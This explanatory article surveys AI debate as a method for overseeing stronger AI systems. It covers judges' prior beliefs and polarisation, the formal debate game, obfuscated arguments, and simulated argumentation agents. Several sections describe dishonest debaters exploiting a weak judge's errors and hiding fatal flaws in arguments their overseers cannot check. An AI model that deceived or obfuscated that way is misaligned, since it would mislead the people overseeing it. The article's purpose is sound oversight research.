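# Do debate protocols bring judges to the truth or drive them apart?

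## Judges, debaters and two separate questions

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their answers. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks one answer, and the system that argued for it earns a reward. The rules of the exchange are called a *debate protocol*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. Dialogue systems were too poor at the time to argue in prose, so most of the experiments came later.

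*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a debate protocol works. The study used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, with questions that most readers got wrong if they had only 45 seconds to look at the text. In one arm of the study, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 could read the whole story, while the human judge had only the question and two possible answers. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge could tell real lines from invented ones. After each round, the judge wrote down a probability for each answer, asked the debaters any questions, and either called for another round or ended the debate.

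A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave its answer at the end. If the judge ended at 80% for answer A, the advocate of A scored −0.32 and the advocate of B scored −2.32. A perfect score of zero required the judge to be certain of the debater's answer. GPT-4 only followed a prompt, but the human debaters in other arms of the study competed for this score on a leaderboard, and a developer training debaters would give the models a similar score as feedback. Which answer is true affects the score only through the judge's final probability.

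Debate is appealing because it may help where the usual ways of checking an AI system fail. Irving and colleagues point out that for some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result. Some answers, though, have flaws too subtle for the person to find alone, and an opponent who gains by exposing those flaws can point them out. In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a formal argument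 about ideal play partly supports this.

To measure what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues devised *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer has a 50% chance of being right, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, so the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. With human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4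 did the arguing, judges were equally accurate under both protocols.

In those experiments the judge was ignorant of the subject. Judges started out with between 45% and 55% confidence in 91% of the debates, as one would expect, since hardly anyone has views about the plot of an obscure story. But people come to questions about vaccines or the climate with a *prior belief*, an opinion formed before they have read any arguments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues asked whether any reply could dislodge a false statement that the judge already believes, given that people tend to evaluate arguments by whether they like the conclusion. They left the answer to experiment.

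Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built their questions around this worry. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept the claim that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, and to reject the true statement that it restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues call a judge with the right general belief *grounded* and a judge with the wrong one *erroneous*. If the arguments on each side persuade only the judges who already lean that way, a debate pushes the two camps further apart, and a debater's reward depends on which camp its judge belongs to.

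Driving judges apart would be *polarisation* of opinions, in which views on an issue separate into groups that agree internally but differ from each other. Simulated groups also polarise in this sense when their members argue from their own premises. Dislike between groups is separate. Supporters of two parties can come to detest each other without changing their views on tax, and an experiment that asks judges which answer is true will not detect this. Psychologists also use "group polarisation" to describe a whole group shifting to a more extreme position than its members held before they talked. For example, three judges who give a claim probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 might all give it 0.90 after discussing it, which is group polarisation even though they now agree more closely.

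### Accuracy and the gap between judge groups

People who hope that debate will "bring judges to the truth" often want judges to get more answers right and also want judges who initially disagreed to end up closer together. Debate can achieve one without the other, so each needs its own measure. *Accuracy* is the share of all judgments that pick the true answer. The *gap between judge groups* is the share of initially right judges who pick the true answer minus the share of initially wrong judges who do. Experimenters often sort judges by their general belief about the topic, so a judge can count as initially right and still get a particular question wrong.

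The figures below are invented and assume that the two groups have the same number of judges. The first row shows the situation before the debate, and each of the other rows shows a possible result.

| | Initially right judges who pick the truth | Initially wrong judges who pick the truth | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |
| Convergence on truth | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
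| Both groups improve, unequally | 98% | 30% | 64% | 68 points |
| Agreement on a falsehood | 15% | 5% | 10% | 10 points |
| Polarisation | 85% | 5% | 45% | 80 points |

Only the second row shows *convergence on truth*, since accuracy rises and the gap shrinks. The fourth row has the smallest gap in the table, but a protocol that produced it would be very bad. The third row is harder to judge because every group gains from the debate, yet the groups end further apart. Anyone who looked only at the gap would count a useful protocol as a failure.

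Real experiments have produced several such mixtures. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Debate raised the first group from 64.2% to 71.1% correct and the second from 62.0% to 69.0%, so the difference between them stayed at about two points. The result is encouraging about accuracy, but it provides little evidence on whether debate can reconcile people. However opposed the judges were on the pandemic in general, there was almost no gap to close on these claims.

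Carro and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and instructed it to hold either a right general belief (grounded judges) or a wrong one (erroneous judges). Debate widened the accuracy gap between the two groups from 78 to 85 points, as grounded judges rose from 91.4% to 93.4% and erroneous judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy narrowed the gap from 81 points to 54, with grounded judges falling from 92% to 75% and erroneous judges rising from 11% to 21%. Overall accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% with debate and from 51.5% to 48% with consultancy, and neither change was statistically significant. Consultancy was therefore better at bringing the two groups together, but it did so largely by talking judges out of correct answers.

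### What one debate can do to two judges

It would be natural to blame any widening of the gap on bad reasoning. Some arithmetic shows why that is too quick. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a belief should respond to evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4; a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use the rule in this form:

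odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. For a judge, the evidence is the whole debate, including any points a debater failed to answer.

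Suppose two judges initially give a true claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Both find that the debate favours the claim by 4 to 1. The doubter's odds rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 0.50, and the believer's rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 0.94. Both judges have moved towards the truth, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.44.

If the judges instead start at 0.05 and 0.5 and read the same debate in the same way, the first judge's odds rise from 1/19 to 4/19, a probability of 0.17, and the second's from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.80. Both again improve, but the gap between them grows from 0.45 to 0.63. Neither judge has made a mistake or treated the evidence unfairly. The gap grows because multiplying the odds by four changes a probability much more near the middle of the scale than near the ends, where the first judge started. A second round of equally strong evidence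 would bring them to 0.46 and 0.94, and a third to 0.77 and 0.98, so a short debate can widen a disagreement that a longer one would have narrowed.

The second pair also shows that counting verdicts can hide large changes in belief. If each judge picks the answer that looks more likely, the judge who went from 0.05 to 0.17 still picks the false one, so accuracy stays the same even though that judge's odds on the truth have roughly quadrupled.

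In the third case, the judges again start at 0.2 and 0.8, but they read the same debate in opposite directions. The doubter treats the debate as 2-to-1 evidence against the claim and ends with odds of 0.125, a probability of 0.11. The believer treats it as 2-to-1 evidence for the claim and ends with odds of 8, a probability of 0.89. The distance between them has grown from 0.60 to 0.78, while their average belief in the truth is still 0.5. This is polarisation in the strict sense, because each judge has moved away from the other. The judge at 0.11 will reward the debater who argued for the falsehood, whether or not that judge reasoned well.

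Biased processing, meaning that a judge accepts arguments more readily when they fit an opinion already held, would produce these numbers, but different background beliefs could too. Jern and colleagues describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, uses a test score of 50, which impresses a manager who knows that the maximum is 60 and disappoints one who takes it for a percentage. Judges in a debate have many chances to diverge in this way. When a debater cites a health agency, a judge who trusts the agency counts the citation in favour of the claim, while a judge who thinks the agency hides inconvenient facts may count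 it against.

Two judges can move in opposite directions only if they differ in some way like this. Suppose they agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, and differ only in their prior belief in the claim. A judge's belief rises if the first probability is larger and falls if the second is larger. Both judges use the same two probabilities, so they cannot move in opposite directions. For the same reason, a doubter and a believer cannot meet in the middle by moving towards each other. Judges who share a reading of the evidence can get closer only by moving in the same direction, as the pair at 0.2 and 0.8 did when both read the debate as 4 to 1.

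This largely excuses judges who polarise in a single debate, if they came to it with different background beliefs. Polarisation that an observer could predict over many debates is harder to defend. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, on the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal their own estimate of what their rational opinion will be later. If a judge at 0.2 thinks there is a three in four chance that the coming debate will lower that figure to 0.11, the judge must expect it to rise to about 0.47 otherwise, or should have started lower. A sceptic who expects to leave every debate more sceptical therefore breaks the rule, whatever their background beliefs. Dorst grants that people still polarise in predictable ways, but would rather give up the standard assumptions than conclude that they are all being irrational.

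## The AI debate game and what its guarantee assumes about the judge

The formal argument for AI debate does not include the judge's prior belief. Irving and colleagues describe debate as a game and ask what happens when both debaters play as well as possible before a judge who follows a fixed rule. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and the judge then names a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

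In the original game, nobody has to lie and both debaters may give the same answer, whereas experimenters usually assign one debater the false answer. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater does best by being honest. A developer could hope to reach that strategy through self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, a method that had already produced superhuman Go players. Irving and colleagues treat the advantage of honesty as an empirical matter, and it might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

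Their holiday debate shows how the game narrows a question. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover the beaches, the Alaskan summer, the time of year and rival destinations such as Hawaii. The debaters mention almost none of this. Once the advocate of Bali answers the passport objection, the dispute is about whether an expedited passport takes two weeks, which a judge can look up. A debater who drops the passport at that point and proposes Hawaii has conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and loses. The debate ends when one debater has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. If an argument about the beaches had been a better reply, a strong debater would have used it, so the one line of argument the judge hears is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur can tell which of two professional Go players is probably stronger by counting the score at the end of a game,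 without following the moves.

### Why a short debate can settle a very long argument

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ states, so such a computation may run for an exponential number of steps, far more than H could carry out. Working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is a PSPACE problem.

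On its own, H can answer only the questions that it can work out directly. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence, x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A second debater can then attack x with a reply, y. The first debater has a winning argument for the statement q if some x survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here ∃x means "there is an x", ∀y means "for every y", and H = 1 means that the judge accepts the statement. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". A textbook theorem shows that if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this type can express every problem in PSPACE.

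The judge H runs only once, on the statements the debaters made, so it never has to examine all those possible replies. If q is true, the first debater has an opening that leaves a good answer to every reply, and to every later reply, so that H accepts at the end. If q is false, the second debater can refute every opening. The debater on the right side can therefore force a win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a prime-counting task. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

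| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 15 is not prime, so Alice loses. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and 100 rounds would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which no computer could examine one at a time. The same halving works for any long deterministic computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

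The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs in order to know which half is wrong. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues could test the idea only in a much simpler setting, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing a pixel, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. A search program chose the moves to approximate optimal play. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

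Those figures depended on a rule requiring the liar to name a false digit at the start. Without this rule, the liar could win through any mistake by the judge, and accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The lies that still worked under the stricter rule exploited weaknesses of the judge, which easily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest player could not point to the empty background where an 8 would have had a stroke. The experiment showed that the rules of a debate can favour honesty, but this judge had no prior opinion about the image.

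### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and this mattered in practice. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. An honest debater who guessed at each split would still be pursuing a false claim after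 20 splits in only about one in a million debates.

Honest and dishonest debaters can both insist that an opponent's long, complicated argument must contain an error somewhere, so the judge cannot always side with the doubter. Barnes and Christiano did not expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than following the proof. They worried more about physics, where they managed to construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues for that sub-claim, and repeats. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has several substantial falsehoods to build on, and the opponent does not know which sub-claims are false. Barnes and Christiano concluded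 that judges can trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

One response is to keep the argument short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require a debater to write out every step in a form that people can judge. The opponent looks for a false step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if a dishonest opponent has exponentially more. This guarantee assumes that somebody can write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a system defending a large piece of software would have to document how every part works and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

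*Prover-estimator debate*, the alternative they propose, lets Bob doubt an argument without finding its flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. Bob's estimates for the new parts imply a probability for that sub-claim, which may differ from his earlier one. Alice's reward grows with the difference if she named the right direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

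Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate is off by about 0.01, and she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. If Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim and has a *stable* argument, she can win whatever strategy Bob uses. Stability means, roughly, that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that takes about as much computation as hers and limits her average reward according to how often her answers are right. The second result does not require stability, but it holds on average over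 many questions, so the judge may be misled on some.

Many true arguments are unstable. If a proof has 100 indispensable steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, there is only a 37% chance that the whole proof is sound. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

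A later protocol offers a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice defends a statistical assumption by citing the research literature. Everyone agrees that the assumption is acceptable if a majority of papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds meet both conditions. If there is no such majority, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in her favour. Bob does not need to know which ones they are. If he picks a paper at random from her two thirds, his chance of finding one of them is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

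If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him win by showing that her argument is this sensitive. For other kinds of argument, Bob solves an optimisation problem to find how sensitive the argument is and the probability with which he should pick each sub-claim.

The debate then moves to the sub-claim that Bob picked, and Alice has to break that down too. If Bob has a 1/4 chance of picking an error at each level, his chance of following errors through three levels is 1/64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose a false claim with 95% probability. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive check would involve 970,299 final claims.

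Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins and that enough repetitions will almost certainly expose a dishonest one. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's, which could make training less stable. Alice must still be able to answer the sub-claims and find an argument that is not too sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can access human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

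### What several judges have to agree on

Li and colleagues note that all the theoretical work on debate so far models human judgment as an *oracle*, a box that takes a question and returns an answer. The theorems define the correct answer to a large question as whatever follows from the oracle's answers to small ones. If people are wrong about a small question, their mistake can carry through to the verdict even when both debaters play optimally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later protocols.

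Under the theory, therefore, how far debate brings opposed judges together depends on how much less they disagree about small claims than about large ones. Suppose a debate on a divisive question comes down to one small true claim, and the judges agree that this claim settles the matter. If they all accept it, they all give the right verdict, whether they started at 0.05 or 0.95, so accuracy is 100% and the gap between judge groups is zero. If 90% of the initially right judges accept the claim but only 60% of the initially wrong judges do, then with groups of equal size accuracy is 75%, and the gap in correct verdicts is 30 points, the same as the gap in accepting the claim.

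When judges differ on the final claim, the same debate can produce opposite verdicts. At the end of the holiday debate, one judge might trust the passport office's figure of two weeks and choose Bali, while another, who once waited two months for an expedited passport, chooses Alaska. Neither debater has played badly, and both judges have applied the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In that case, there may be no further statement that would help.

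Judges can also agree on the final claim and disagree about what follows from it. In the example of the research literature, a judge who believes that journals suppress unwelcome findings may accept that one paper supports Alice and still deny that a majority of papers settles the question. Li and colleagues assume that, before the debate starts, everybody accepts the rule for combining sub-claims, but on contested subjects that rule may be what people disagree about.

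Even rare errors by the judge can weaken the guarantee. In the three-level example above, suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, at random. An honest Alice would then get through all 190 repetitions without a loss only about 15% of the time. The judge could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose as few as 1.6% of the repetitions, which is hard to distinguish from 1% in 190 repetitions. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming an oracle that never errs.

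Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting cannot remove errors that most of the judges share. It also hides disagreement between them without resolving it, because it replaces their verdicts with one.

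Whether judges are good enough at the final check is a question for experiments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that weaker AI judges benefited from hearing a critic in three of the five model pairings tested. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not determine what else the judge comes to believe from the debate.

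Economists had already studied what a decision-maker can learn from people with a stake in the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume that these people can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. A sophisticated decision-maker may then need only one informant. For example, a seller has a reason to reveal everything if the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out. A naive buyer takes the seller's selection of facts at face value, so the seller can leave out unfavorable ones. Competition between informants can protect a naive decision-maker if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, one of them gains by supplying the missing facts.

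Two debaters with opposite answers, one of them true, fit this description well. But AI debaters can lie, so the judge's final check has to catch the lies that verifiable reports rule out in Milgrom and Roberts's model. That model also requires the decision-maker to draw the right conclusion once all the facts are out. The two managers who disagreed about a test score of 50 would agree if somebody proved to them that the maximum was 60, provided that both accepted the proof.

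## Simulated groups that attack and fortify

A proof can settle a disagreement only between people who accept its premises. In *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, Kopecky (2022) simulated groups whose members often argue from premises that others in the group reject. Each member, or *agent*, is a list of opinions with a few rules for arguing and for changing those opinions, not a language model. In several earlier simulations, groups polarised because agents could remember only a handful of reasons or talked mainly to agents who already agreed with them. Kopecky's agents remember every argument, hear everything anyone says, are equally likely to address an ally or an opponent, and never contradict themselves. Their opinions still separate into clusters, and the distance between the clusters depends largely on whose premises the agents argue from.

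### How an argument limits what an agent can believe

An agent's *position* assigns True or False to every sentence under discussion. The main experiment uses 20 sentences, p₁ to p₂₀, so there are 2²⁰ possible positions, or 1,048,576. The sentences have no content. An argument consists of two or three premises and a conclusion, for example

(p₁ ∧ p₂) ⇒ ¬p₃

which reads "if p₁ and p₂ are true, then p₃ is false". All agents agree that every argument is valid. They may dispute the premises, but an agent who accepts all of them must accept the conclusion too. Each argument is therefore a constraint on positions. The first argument in a debate rules out one position in eight if it has two premises, and one in sixteen if it has three.

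Kopecky's smallest example has two agents and three sentences, which could be "the buses are frequent", "the buses are cheap" and "the city should build a tram". Maria accepts the first two and rejects the third. Tom holds the opposite view on all three. Maria argues that the buses are frequent and cheap, so the city should not build a tram. Tom grants that her conclusion follows from her premises, but he rejects both premises, so he can keep his whole position. Her argument rules out only one of the eight possible positions, the one that accepts all three sentences.

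Suppose a third agent, Ines, agrees with Maria that the buses are frequent and cheap but wants a tram anyway. She has to change something. Agents in her situation move to the closest *coherent* position, the one that satisfies every argument so far and changes the fewest opinions. The number of sentences on which two positions differ is their *Hamming distance*. Ines could give up the tram, decide that the buses are not frequent, or decide that they are not cheap. Each option changes one opinion, so she picks one at random and has only a one in three chance of accepting Maria's conclusion.

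Kopecky (2022), in *GAP.11 handout for Rational issue polarisation among agents with perfect memory*, defends this rule by citing philosophers who hold that a rational person revises as few beliefs as possible. Agents following the rule also never copy each other, because each looks for the nearest position that the arguments allow, whether or not anyone else holds it.

### Four ways to choose an argument

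At each step, the program draws two agents at random, a speaker and a target. The speaker introduces an argument that the whole group hears, and every agent whose position it rules out immediately changes position. The speaker must leave at least one coherent position available, and nobody can use the same set of premises twice.

In most runs, all the agents follow one of four strategies. An agent that *attacks* argues from premises it accepts to a conclusion that the target rejects. An agent that *fortifies* takes both premises and conclusion from its own position and ignores the target's opinions. An agent that *converts* argues from premises that the target accepts to a conclusion that the agent itself accepts. An agent that *undercuts* argues from premises that the target accepts to a conclusion that the target rejects.

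When speakers attack or undercut, they also avoid conclusions that contradict their own position. Since every agent in this version has an opinion on every sentence, the speaker accepts the conclusion under all four strategies. The strategies therefore differ in only two respects:

| | Any conclusion the speaker accepts | Only a conclusion the target rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Premises the speaker accepts | Fortify | Attack |
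| Premises the target accepts | Convert | Undercut |

Maria's argument to Tom is an attack. She could instead undercut him by arguing that the buses are infrequent and expensive, so the city should spend its money on improving them and not on a tram. She believes neither premise, but Tom believes both, so he would have to change one of his three opinions.

An undercut always makes its target move. At the start of a run, when positions are random, a convert argument does so about half the time, because the target may already accept the conclusion. An attack with two premises does so about a quarter of the time, because the target has to share both premises by chance. A fortify argument with two premises does so one time in eight.

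### Measuring the constraint and the distance

The number of arguments is a poor guide to how far a debate has progressed, since some arguments rule out many positions and others hardly any. Kopecky uses *inferential density*, a measure from earlier work by Gregor Betz:

D = (n − log₂ |Γ|) / n

Here n is the number of sentences and |Γ| is the number of positions that are still coherent. Before anyone has argued, all 2²⁰ positions are open and the density D is 0. A first argument with two premises leaves 917,504 positions and raises D to about 0.01. When D reaches 0.8, only 16 positions are left, as many as an agent could reach with four free choices between True and False. The runs stopped there, after an average of 91 arguments when agents undercut and 131 when they fortified.

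To measure polarisation, a clustering algorithm first sorts the agents into groups with similar positions. *Group divergence* then compares each agent's distance from its own group with its distance from everybody else:

divergence = (1/N) Σᵢ | mean distance from i to its own group − mean distance from i to the other groups |

The sum runs over all N agents. Each distance is a Hamming distance divided by the number of sentences, so it lies between 0 and 1. An agent that differs from its own group on an average of 3 sentences out of 20, and from the other groups on 11, contributes |0.15 − 0.55| = 0.40. Divergence is 1 when two groups are each unanimous and disagree with each other on every sentence. It is close to 0 when agents are about as far from their own group as from the others.

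### What happened in the runs

Kopecky ran each strategy 1,000 times with 50 agents, 20 sentences and random starting positions. Another 1,000 runs used an "any" strategy, in which the speaker picks one of the four at random each time. The first row below gives the mean divergence when these runs reached a density of 0.8. The other rows come from two variations on the experiment.

| | Attack | Fortify | Any | Undercut | Convert |
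|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, 20 sentences, 2–3 premises | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 20 agents, 10 sentences, 2–3 premises | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 50 agents, 20 sentences, 2–4 premises | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In the main experiment, an average agent in an attacking group disagreed with outsiders on about eight more sentences than with members of its own group, compared with about six in a converting group. Arguing from the other side's premises, as converting groups did, led to less polarisation than attacking, but polarisation still rose on average under every strategy.

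Convert groups, which argue from their targets' premises, avoided polarisation much more often than attack groups, a larger difference than the averages suggest. Divergence was below 0.2, little or no higher than at the start, in 16% of convert runs but only 0.8% of attack runs. It was at least 0.4 in 19% of convert runs and about 43% of attack runs. In the most polarised tenth of runs, however, mean divergence was similar, at 0.50 for convert and 0.54 for attack.

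Agreement within groups also rose, closely tracking density, and to a similar extent under all the strategies. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because once a debate reaches a density of 0.8, at most 16 positions remain for the 50 agents, so many of them must agree on everything. The distance between groups is more informative, because the remaining positions could be close together or far apart.

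### Whose premises, and how hostile a conclusion

In the main experiment, polarisation depended more on whose premises speakers used than on whether they challenged the target's opinions. Divergence was 0.10 higher when speakers used their own premises rather than the target's, but only 0.02 higher when they argued for a conclusion the target rejected than when they did not. Undercutting groups ended with a divergence of 0.31 and attacking groups with 0.41, even though speakers in both always argue for something the target rejects.

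This advantage was larger with 20 agents and 10 sentences, but only slight when arguments could have up to four premises. In that case, the choice of premises made a difference of 0.06 or 0.07 and the choice of conclusion 0.05 or 0.06, so hostility was no longer a minor factor.

The tram example suggests why arguing from the speaker's own premises drives groups apart. Maria's first argument doesn't affect Maria, who already accepts its conclusion, or Tom, who rejects its premises. It affects only Ines, who differs from Maria on one sentence and from Tom on two. If Ines changes her mind about the tram, she agrees with Maria on all three sentences and with Tom on none. If she changes her mind about the buses, she differs from Tom on one sentence and from Maria on two. Either way, she moves closer to one of them and further from the other. Repeated often enough, arguments of this type can eliminate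 mixed opinions and leave the opposed camps unchanged.

Maria's undercut has the opposite effect. It rules out Tom's position, and each of the three changes open to him removes one of his disagreements with her. The distance between them therefore falls from three sentences to two, though the chance that he gives up the tram is only one in three. With more agents and more sentences, a change that brings someone closer to the speaker may take them further from a third agent, which helps to explain why converting groups can polarise too.

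Kopecky tested the extreme case by starting some runs with two groups of 25 agents. The members of each group agreed with each other on all 20 sentences and disagreed with the other group on every one. When these agents attacked or fortified, divergence stayed at its maximum for the whole run. The rules guarantee this, because everyone in the speaker's group accepts both the premises and the conclusion, and everyone in the other group rejects all the premises. No argument can rule out a position that somebody holds, so nobody changes position.

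When a member of one group converts or undercuts a member of the other, all 25 agents in the target's group have to change their opinions. Since the groups start out in total disagreement, any change brings them closer to the speaker's group. Agents with several equally small changes available choose one at random, so the group also starts to lose its unanimity. In these runs divergence fell quickly to a much lower level. A mixture of the four strategies reduced it more slowly.

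### A version with suspended judgement

It is unrealistic for a debater to have a firm opinion on every sentence. Kopecky (2025), in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, also describes a later version in which agents can suspend judgement. An attack or an undercut can then aim at a conclusion on which the target has no opinion. The arguments branch out from a few key sentences, with later arguments supporting or challenging the premises of earlier ones. New sentences can also enter during the debate, and each agent either gives them a random truth value or suspends judgement on them.

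Runs of this version had 12 agents, who typically began with 15 sentences and received five more. When starting opinions were random, attack and fortify again produced clearly more divergence than convert and undercut. In other runs, the agents began in three opposed groups of four. Convert and undercut brought these groups much closer together, while attack and fortify had far less effect. Agents who fortified stayed almost completely polarised for a long time if no new sentences arrived. New sentences reduced the polarisation because the agents' opinions on them did not follow the existing divisions, so members of different groups agreed on some of them.

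In the most surprising runs, agents began by agreeing on 80% of the sentences. Groups that fortified still diverged, and their divergence was among the highest for any starting condition. Each speaker in these groups only adds reasons for what it already thinks, and small initial differences grow into large ones without anyone having to challenge anyone else. Kopecky found the largest effect in this version among agents who kept fortifying their own beliefs, whereas attacking had been the most polarising strategy in the first version.

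### Why agreement is certain in the end

A debate that continues long enough can reach a density of 1. The formula then gives log₂ |Γ| = 0, so exactly one position remains coherent. Every agent must hold a coherent position, so they all hold that one, and divergence is zero under any strategy.

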